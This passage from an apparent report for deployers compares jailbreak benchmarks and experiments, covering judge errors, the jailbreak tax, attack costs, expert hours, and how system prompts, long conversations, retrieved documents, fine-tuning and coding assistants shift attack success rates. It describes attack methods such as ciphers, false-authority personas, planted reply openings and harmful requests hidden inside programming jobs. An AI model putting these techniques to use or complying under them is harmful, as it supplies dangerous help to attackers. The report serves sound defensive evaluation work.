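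Version 0.5 had a similar problem. Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models and found that safe replies fell from 79.89 per cent on plain requests to 60.07 per cent under attack. Their judge wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of safe replies when it was checked. That error rate cannot have held on plain requests, where the judge flagged only 20.11 per cent of all replies. Under attack it flagged 39.93 per cent, so its error rates are possible there. If they held, the true unsafe rate under attack was about 19 per cent, roughly half the published figure.

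The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, although models may have improved in the year between versions.

### Whether a jailbreak gives the attacker anything useful

The MLCommons judge counts a reply as unsafe if it gives actionable help with a harmful act or treats the act as acceptable, so a reply that praises a crime but gives no actionable help still counts as a successful attack. This definition suits a deployer worried about what a chatbot might say under the company's name, but counting such replies overstates how much help a criminal would get.

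A detailed reply can also be wrong. Researchers can't easily check whether bomb instructions would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent. The team called this loss the jailbreak tax. A test that counted only refusals would have scored the wrong answers as successful jailbreaks.

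Newer evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1 per cent of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when it had the maximum time to think. Most of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and the losses differed partly because stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not.

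The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8 per cent on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12 per cent on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, in which the model carries out a piece of work instead of answering a question, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 per cent. But the best attacks may cause almost no loss. Opus 4.6 lost just 2 per cent under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that was the most effective of the 28 at evading Anthropic's classifiers.

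These figures may somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the jailbroken model and reported the best score for each combination of jailbreak and test. An attacker without the answer key would find it harder to tell which way was best. Even so, the trend supports the researchers' advice that providers should not count on jailbreaks to make a frontier model much less capable.

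A deployer's risk can therefore grow while the attack success rate stays the same. If a provider upgrades the model behind an endpoint and 5 per cent of attacks still succeed, each success may give the attacker better help than before.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks commercial endpoints by what it costs to break them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the method. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, encodings and claims of false authority, mostly from published papers and public forums. These combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

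They tried the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they went in stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain, and had to succeed on at least four to continue in that domain.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests, and again had to succeed on at least half.
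3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Endpoint | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor $14,200 |
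| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor $14,200 |

The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a sample in which no attack worked, so the rule of three gives only a lower limit on how many attacks an attacker should expect to try. Testing more attacks without a success would raise that limit, so the $14,200 partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues give the same lower limit for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four endpoints.

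Even when an endpoint can be jailbroken, the estimated cost depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical report also models an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and then tests the one that passes on about 100 requests to confirm that it is reliable. This attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the screening. The endpoints rank in the same order under every method that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. The amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

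In the same announcement, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain. That is a stronger claim than the one in the technical report, which counts an attack if it reaches 75 per cent in a single domain. A buyer who cares about one type of misuse should look at the result for that domain.

FAR.AI's judge erred in the opposite direction from MLCommons'. In a check against 600 human-labelled replies, it missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the other replies. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests before the judge recorded a 75 per cent success rate, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published count. It is harder to tell how often the judge misses successes on well-defended endpoints, because none of the 200 replies in the check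 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak.

The tests included no adaptive attacks. The expert red-teamer chose promising combinations in advance, spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies, and did not refine them against each target. Universal jailbreaks were still far more common among the expert's attacks than among random ones, at 77 per cent against 6 per cent for Grok 4.5. On the two endpoints that were jailbroken, random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same domains. A deployer with little money for testing can therefore use random combinations to find the domains where such an endpoint is weak, but not to measure how weak it is against a skilled attacker.

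### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured robustness by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of its team, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. The second took more than seven hours. Even so, the institute had broken every model it had tried.

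One model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to providers focusing their investment on preventing a few kinds of misuse. The five-hour figure offers little reassurance to a deployer mainly concerned about hate speech or fraud, because the ten-minute figure may be closer to its case.

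Davies also doubts that greater capability alone makes models robust. In a public attack competition, scores on a general capability test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance. The most capable model may therefore be a poor choice for an application that strangers will attack.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger total, about 1,700 hours of attacks on a system protected by the company's newer classifiers. No attacker got full answers to all eight weapons questions. If such attacks were found at random and at a steady rate, the rule of three would put the average time to find one above about 570 hours. That estimate assumes that future attackers will be no more skilled, and skill makes a great difference. The Decoder reported that the UK institute needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's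 GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies' endpoints and different kinds of misuse. But they show that hours of testing are hard to interpret without knowing who the attackers were and what counted as success.

### Computing power

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring the effort of an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. Unlike hours or prices, this number doesn't depend on the people involved or on what a provider charges. In their example, two models both end up writing a defamatory article, one at once and the other on the tenth try. After ten tries both have an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but breaking the second took about ten times the effort.

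They estimate the operations for each pass through a model as roughly twice its number of parameters times the length of the text. They then add the operations used by the judge and by any model that helps the attacker. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations, which gives a risk–compute curve. A useful summary of the curve is the number of operations at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

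Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on ten open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and allowed at most ten queries per request. On one fully trained 8-billion-parameter model, ready-made templates succeeded on half of the requests after about 26 trillion operations per request, while a method that optimises the prompt needed about 504 trillion. The templates also succeeded more often, on 90 per cent of requests after ten queries compared with 54 per cent for the optimisation method. Within a single model, the effort needed varied up to about fivefold between types of harm.

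Extra safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received more safety training. With the extra training, the success rate of an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt fell from 98 to 75 per cent, but the success rate of the mathematical optimisation attack rose from 36 to 67 per cent. A deployer who saw only the first result would conclude that the new version was safer.

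All of these attacks took little computing time. Running the template or rewriting attack on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The method is better for comparing models and attacks than for judging whether the computing time required would deter anyone.

A count of operations also works poorly for commercial endpoints. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that it merges resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders usually cannot calculate it for a closed model. The number of calls is the better measure for an attacker who has plenty of computing power but can make only a few calls to the endpoint before the provider closes the account.

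### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two tests

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the three large models that gave fewer unsafe replies under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) had reported nearly the opposite. The model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but complied with 98 to 100 per cent of them under each of three attacks.

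The attacks took little work. One was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes of effort and worked unchanged on every request. Another, which invented a privileged identity for the user, took 45 minutes to develop, and the third, which planted the start of a favourable reply, took 150. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax does little to reduce the risk here. FAR.AI even used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the requests for its leaderboard.

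Some of the difference comes from how the tests were set up. Two of FAR.AI's attacks used parts of the input that MLCommons' attackers did not control, such as the system prompt. But the public jailbreak used only the user's message, as the MLCommons attacks did. The requests also differed, since MLCommons included categories such as defamation and privacy. Its error-prone judge may also have flagged harmless replies to plain requests, which would raise the baseline and narrow the gap.

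The main reason is probably that the two tests measure different things. MLCommons averaged the results of eleven attacks, which its researchers had tuned on other models. Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that would break this one. A model can resist most of a fixed collection of attacks and still fail against a single prompt, as in the example of the attack that works 90 per cent of the time. MLCommons does not publish each model's results by type of attack, so outsiders cannot see whether any of the eleven came close.

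FAR.AI's result is the more relevant of the two for most deployers, because attackers can use the prompt that works, and in this case it was already public. The negative Resilience Gap is useful for comparing how models respond to a broad range of known techniques, but it puts no upper bound on the damage the best technique can do.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly jailbroke it. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its system card that the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. The trade site Forkast reported that the jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model, acting as an agent, looked for software vulnerabilities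 and developed ways to exploit them.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement between these results. The institute attacked pre-launch versions, and OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI tested the public endpoint in mid-July, when those fixes should have been in place. But fixing a known attack doesn't necessarily stop the next one, and the institute found new jailbreaks in each round.

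The method matters at least as much. The institute's experts spend their time looking for new attacks, whereas FAR.AI sent combinations it had fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost more, but note that such attacks can work especially well on the most robust endpoints. The tasks also differed, since FAR.AI scored written replies to direct requests and gave the model no tools.

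The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while the institute found one in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

Providers also search for attacks themselves. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to one GPU running for about 80 years. That is far more computing than most attackers could afford, but an automated search doesn't replace human experts, who may think of attacks it wasn't set up to try.

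A deployer can draw a firmer conclusion from a failure on FAR.AI's test than from a pass. If random combinations of known tricks break an endpoint for $58, almost anyone with the right tools can do it. Timm and colleagues designed their standard as a minimum for this reason, and say that meeting it does not make a model secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass is good evidence that a casual attacker with recycled prompts will usually fail. The institute's results are a better guide to what would happen against a skilled team with a few days to work on it, and they suggest that the team would probably get through.

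## Experiments that change the system around the model

Most deployers begin by writing a system prompt, and even an ordinary one can make the same jailbreak far more or far less effective. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2 to 58 per cent in the most extreme case and fell from 54 to 2 per cent in another.

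### The same attack under different system prompts

Park and colleagues prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests on seven open models, using three published methods. In one, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. Another uses the probabilities that the target assigns to its next words, and the third requires full access to the target's internals. They developed each jailbreak against the model in its default state, then sent exactly the same text to the model under five new system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality from the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, and none was meant to affect safety.

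The rise to 58 per cent came from a persona that told Llama-2-7B to be conscientious, disciplined and cautious. The fall to 2 per cent came from an agreeable persona given to Llama-3.1-8B and tested with a different attack. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona raised the ASR. Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, so many of the smaller rises could be chance. The largest is not, since the conscientious persona also raised Llama-2-7B's ASR from 1.5 to 53.9 per cent on a set of 520 requests.

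Without a jailbreak, no harmful request succeeded under any of the system prompts. A deployer who tested a new system prompt with plain harmful requests would have noticed no difference.

No persona was safe or dangerous in general. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised the success rate of one attack by 56 percentage points but did not raise that of another. The wording of a persona also mattered. On Llama-2-13B, the original agreeable persona lowered the attack success rate from the default 14 per cent to 6 per cent, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18 per cent.

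Park and colleagues also tried 15 roles that people had shared online for their own use. On Llama-2-13B, the ASR ranged from 4 per cent for a performance engineer to 64 per cent for a philosophy tutor. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 roles raised the ASR above the default 2 per cent. The lowest was 10 per cent, for an executive assistant, and the highest was 86 per cent, for a creative writing coach.

Keeping the system prompt secret would not have protected these models from this attack. When Park and colleagues developed the attack with the persona already in place, about 80 per cent of the attack texts were identical to those developed without it, and the success rates were no better overall.

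To explain the shifts, Park and colleagues examined the inside of Llama-2-13B. A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space. Earlier researchers had found that refusal is linked to a single direction in that space. Park and colleagues looked for a similar direction that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones just before the model began its reply. A successful jailbreak lay further along the direction they found than a failed one about 97 per cent of the time. Changing the system prompt moved the requests along this direction, and their average position under each prompt correlated strongly with the ASR (0.94). For the user-shared roles the correlation was weaker, at 0.61. Park and colleagues do not claim that the movement causes jailbreaks to succeed.

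Jailbreak tests usually treat the success rate as a function of the model, m, and the attack, a. Park and colleagues add the state, s, that earlier context has put the model in:

ASR(m, a, s)

The context can include the system prompt, the user's instructions and the conversation so far, but the experiment varied only the system prompt. Published scores usually give the attack success rate for a single default state, and MLCommons leaves system prompts and tools out of its benchmark.

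They also propose measuring a model's steadiness as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of its ASR across states. Under one attack, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar default ASRs (88 and 90 per cent) but steadiness scores of 0.88 and 0.62. The score should be read alongside the ASR, because a model that almost always fails also scores highly. Vicuna-7B, for example, scored 0.98 with an ASR that never fell below 94 per cent.

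All seven models are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or 2024. The most dramatic result also depends on the details of the test. On two other sets of requests, Llama-2-7B's ASR stayed at 0 per cent under every persona. Its default ASR rose from 2 per cent to 20 per cent when Park and colleagues allowed the usual randomness in its replies, and the differences between personas narrowed. An ordinary system prompt can have a large effect, but the size of that effect could be very different on a current frontier endpoint with classifiers.

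### Long conversations

A user who can keep talking to a chatbot can change both the state and the attack at the same time. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) reports tests that researchers at the technology company Cisco ran on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single messages, then used an automated attacker that could hold a conversation. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 13 per cent for single messages and 64 per cent for conversations.

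The increase probably came from more than the length of the conversations, because the attacker could also read each refusal and reframe its request. A deployer could shorten conversations to limit the attempts in each one, but an attacker could start a new one using what it had learned.

Cisco's follow-up study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested each of 15 commercial models with 2,006 single messages and about 470 conversational attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2.7 per cent for single messages to 24.7 per cent in conversation for GPT-5.4, from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.1 to 73.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. But Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversational attacks better than single messages, and the rate for Nova Lite fell from about 64 to 29 per cent. The single messages and the conversations came from different collections,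 and Cisco had deliberately included single messages with high success rates. The size of each rise or fall therefore depends partly on how hard the attacks in each collection were to resist.

Conley and Chang avoided that problem by running the same conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. The attack success rate was 88 per cent without reasoning and 43 per cent with it. A deployer who turned reasoning off to save time or money might double the risk without realising it.

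Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. It tested the commercial models without a deployer's system prompt or filters, so the figures are a baseline for deployers rather than a measure of finished applications.

### Retrieved documents

Many applications search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the model along with the user's question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation and use it to make answers more accurate and up to date.

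An experiment on an earlier generation of models found that adding retrieved text could also weaken refusals. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. They used no jailbreaks. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

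Automated judges found dangerous material in only 5.3 per cent of the sets of paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5 per cent of the time when it received one of those sets, and 7.9 per cent of the time when the set was harmless. Replacing every dangerous set with a harmless one would therefore lower the overall rate only from 9.2 to about 7.9 per cent. In some cases the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose, as when it drew on a passage about police GPS trackers to advise on evading pursuit. In others it added dangerous details it had learned in training.

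Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tried to separate the possible causes. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions and measured how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
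| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Automated judges assessed harm separately from accuracy and flagged fewer replies as unsafe than these figures might suggest. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the judges should probably have flagged some of the correct answers they passed, typically descriptions of historical events and non-violent crimes. In other answers the judges passed, the model gave the details but said they were for educational purposes only. For every model, the judges also flagged the most replies as unsafe when the documents contained the answer.

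Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer had a much smaller effect. The judges found that Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their normal rate of unsafe replies or below it, Phi-4 rose slightly, and only Qwen became clearly less safe. In one reply, Qwen said that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from memory. These results partly conflict with An and colleagues, who found that harmless documents accounted for most of the unsafe answers. The two studies tested different models, which probably explains some of the disagreement. An and colleagues also used automated judges to decide which paragraphs were harmless, and those judges may have passed some that contained part of an answer.

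Retrieval can also make jailbreaks less effective. An and colleagues developed jailbreaks against two bare models, using methods that need access to a model's internals. Most of the jailbreaks for Llama-3-8B stopped working once the application added documents. Jailbreaks developed with documents in place worked better, but they were weakened because the added attack text changed which documents the search returned. A test of the bare model may therefore overestimate the risk from jailbreaks of this kind that are developed on it and then copied to the application, and underestimate the risk from plain questions.

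### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A deployer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. This changes m in the formula, and the result is a different model from the one the testers scored.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests until its attack success rate (ASR) was 0 per cent. They then fine-tuned it on harmless examples of following instructions, and the ASR rose to 67 per cent with 100 examples and 68 per cent with 5,000. The researchers did the refusal training themselves, and a provider's might last longer.

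Other researchers found much less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material such as school maths problems. They tracked the models over five passes through the data, because a real deployer would want the version that did the task best. Harmful replies generally increased in the first two passes and then declined. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, the 1-billion-parameter model was less safe, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer.

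Some of the measured harm came from the automated judge's mistakes. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those replies as unsafe. The choice of judge or harmful requests could also change the conclusion. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had already found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results.

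It is hard to predict how fine-tuning a model for medicine will affect its safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two versions fine-tuned for medicine. The original scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions, while one medical version scored 4.8 and the other, UltraMedical, scored 61.2. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently made UltraMedical safer, while three other medical models became less safe. The second paper tested how models control a robot, so the same model may be safer in one medical application and more dangerous in another.

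*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, refusals lasted longer when the examples used in safety training differed from the later fine-tuning data. Defences added during fine-tuning also helped, whichever examples the safety training had used. A deployer usually can't see a provider's safety-training data, so it can't check for similarity in advance and has to test the fine-tuned model instead.

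### Tools and coding assistants

In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they act as agents, which can read files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. They ran two Claude and two Gemini models in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at its default settings. They tested each model on 204 harmful requests from public benchmarks, which gave 816 combinations of request and model.

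Of the 816 requests, 8 succeeded when made directly in Copilot's chat. The count was the same when the request was in a data file or when the prompt asked for a single change to some code. All 816 succeeded when they were embedded in a longer programming job, where the first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges.

Two experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged all 816 answers to be specific, usable and responsive to the request. They apparently labelled only answers from the longer job, so their perfect agreement is little evidence of how well they would have recognised a failure. But even if they had wrongly accepted one answer in ten, the success rate would still have risen from 1 to 90 per cent.

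Kumar and Maple did not test an equally long conversation without the programming, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the tools from that of length. Cisco's results suggest that length alone was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had an ASR of about 13 per cent in Cisco's conversational attacks, but 100 per cent in Copilot. This comparison is rough because the attacks and requests differed.

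The harmful answers appeared in files the assistant was writing, not in its chat replies, so a filter that read only the chat could have missed them. The experiment measured only harmful text, not whether the assistant would use its tools to do damage directly.

### Changes that lower the risk

Some changes around the model make an application safer. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied models with unrelated documents, no model answered more than 3.2 per cent of the harmful questions correctly, partly because the models replied that the documents did not contain the information. A museum guide that searches only the museum's catalogue would retrieve unrelated documents for almost every harmful question. The experiment covered only plain questions, and a jailbreak might still work.

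Telling the model to stay within the documents is a weaker limit. An and colleagues instructed models to answer only from the paragraphs, then repeated the test but also allowed them to use their own knowledge. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same. In another test, they asked harmless questions but supplied unrelated paragraphs, so a model that obeyed the instruction could not have answered any of them. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8 per cent correctly, compared with 1.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

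A model can also give few unsafe answers because it is unhelpful. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers with or without documents, and looked like one of the safest models in the experiment. But it refused 22.2 per cent of harmless questions even though the paragraphs it received contained the answers. None of the other ten models refused more than 4.7 per cent.

The same trade-off applies to a filter that a deployer adds to check messages or replies. Suppose, with invented figures, that an application handles 100,000 conversations, of which 100 include a jailbreak attempt, and that 5 of those attempts would succeed. A filter that stops 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless conversations would prevent 4.5 jailbreaks and block 999 harmless conversations, or 222 for each jailbreak prevented. A bank whose assistant can move money might accept this, but a museum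 probably would not.

The share of attacks that a filter stops also depends on whether the attackers adapt. In a study of twelve defences by Milad Nasr and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues cite, fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. If a vendor reports that its filter stops 99 per cent of a fixed collection of attacks, a deployer should expect it to do worse against attackers who adapt.

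Limits on tools work even when an attack goes unrecognised. If an employee must approve large refunds, the shop is protected whatever its chatbot's ASR, though honest customers with larger claims have to wait. Such limits do not prevent harmful text, which is what Kumar and Maple obtained from Copilot. For that, they recommend inspecting the files that an assistant writes and monitoring whole sessions instead of single messages. They tested neither measure and note that such checks could obstruct legitimate security research.

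### Which safeguards come with the model

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a deployer gets its effects however they obtain the model, though later fine-tuning can weaken those effects. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring protect an application only if its requests pass through the service that runs them.

A provider's own chat product normally runs with the provider's system prompt. A developer who calls the model directly usually writes a new one, which by itself can change the ASR, and also chooses settings such as reasoning. Conley and Chang want providers to publish how these settings affect safety, because customers cannot otherwise tell that one of them might halve or double the ASR. Classifiers can also differ between endpoints, as they did between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model.

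When a cloud company or another reseller serves the model, the deployer has to find out which company runs each safeguard. Kumar and Maple reached Anthropic's and Google's models through Copilot and could not see or control any hidden system prompts or filters. So a test of Claude on Anthropic's own endpoint might not show how Claude behaves inside Copilot. A contract or technical document may list the safeguards that apply. The deployer can also send the same small set of attacks through both routes and compare the results.

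A deployer who downloads a model's weights gets its refusal training but few other safeguards. The company that trained the model cannot ban an attacker who uses the deployer's copy. Chang and colleagues quote Meta as saying that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral as saying that its Large 2 model "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The paper's conversational attacks had an attack success rate of 87 per cent against Meta's Llama 3.3 and 93 per cent against Mistral Large 2.

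### When a ranking of models survives

A deployer choosing between models may not need exact attack success rates if the safest model in a published test is also the safest in the deployer's application. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether this is true.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious persona (Park and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B safer than Llama-2-13B (2% v 14%) | Llama-2-13B safer (14% v 58%) |
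| Conversation, open models (Chang and colleagues) | Gemma-3-1B fifth safest of eight | Gemma-3-1B safest |
| Conversation, commercial models (Conley and Chang) | GPT-5.4 safer than Nova 2 Lite (3% v 34%) | Nova 2 Lite safer (8% v 25%) |
| Documents with the answer (Indira Saravanan and Fraser) | Qwen-2.5-7B third safest of five | Qwen-2.5-7B least safe |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (An and colleagues) | Two Mistral models and Zephyr least safe of eleven | Same three, in the same order |
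| Programming job in Copilot (Kumar and Maple) | Each model answered 1 to 4 of 204 requests | Every model answered all 204 |

Models that did very badly in the simpler test often did badly in the new setting too. Mistral Large 2 came last among the eight open models Cisco tested, on both single messages and conversations, and An and colleagues' three least safe models had the same ranks in both settings. A poor score is therefore a fairly good reason to leave a model off a shortlist, although Nova 2 Lite is an exception.

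Good scores were less informative. Without documents, Llama-2-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of An and colleagues' questions. With documents, Llama's rate rose to about 9 per cent and Claude's to about 1 per cent. The first test could not separate the models because both refused nearly everything, and they differed only when the task became harder. The Copilot experiment could not separate models either, because the attack worked every time.

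A ranking of models is also more likely to change when the new setting requires a skill that some of them lack. Gemma-7B moved up An and colleagues' ranking largely because it was poor at finding answers in documents. Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in Cisco's test, may have benefited similarly if it struggled to follow long conversations, although Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety. A deployer that needs a capable model would gain nothing from safety that results from lacking either skill.

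An earlier ranking of models is least reliable after fine-tuning. The two medical models that scored 4.8 and 61.2 for unsafe responses both started from the same Llama model, so testing the original could not have predicted the difference between them.

Park and colleagues' tests of user-shared roles come closest to the choice a deployer faces. Llama-2-7B looked safer than Llama-2-13B in its default state, but was less safe in 13 of the 15 roles. A deployer can avoid relying on the default result by testing the two or three leading candidates with its own system prompt, documents and tools. Fifty requests, the number Park and colleagues used, would easily be enough to detect a rise from 2 to 58 per cent. A rise from 2 to 8 per cent would mean four successes instead of one, which could be chance. A deployer that cares about differences of that size needs several hundred requests.

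## Repeated tests across new attacks and new model versions

A deployer that tests a model with its own system prompt, documents and tools measures the model's resistance at the time of the test. In the formula ASR(m, a, s), the deployer controls much of the state, s, but attackers keep improving the attack, a, and the provider eventually replaces the model, m. Either change alone can make the score out of date while the deployer still relies on it.

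### The life of a jailbreak

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and studied eleven major groups closely.

One family of jailbreak prompts, called Anarchy, started on Discord, a chat platform where many groups admit only invited users. People there asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Anarchy took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Anyone who tested a model with public jailbreaks during the first three months would have missed it. Most families spread faster, and on average reached the websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

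To see how long jailbreaks kept working, Shen and colleagues tried five prompts from each of the eleven families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

| GPT-3.5 version | Success of plain requests | Average success of 55 jailbreaks | Success of the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
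| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rates for plain requests are high because the questions included topics such as legal opinions and political lobbying, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model often discussed anyway. The June version gave almost no extra protection against the jailbreaks, but the November version gave so much that jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain requests, for a Resilience Gap of about minus 31 points.

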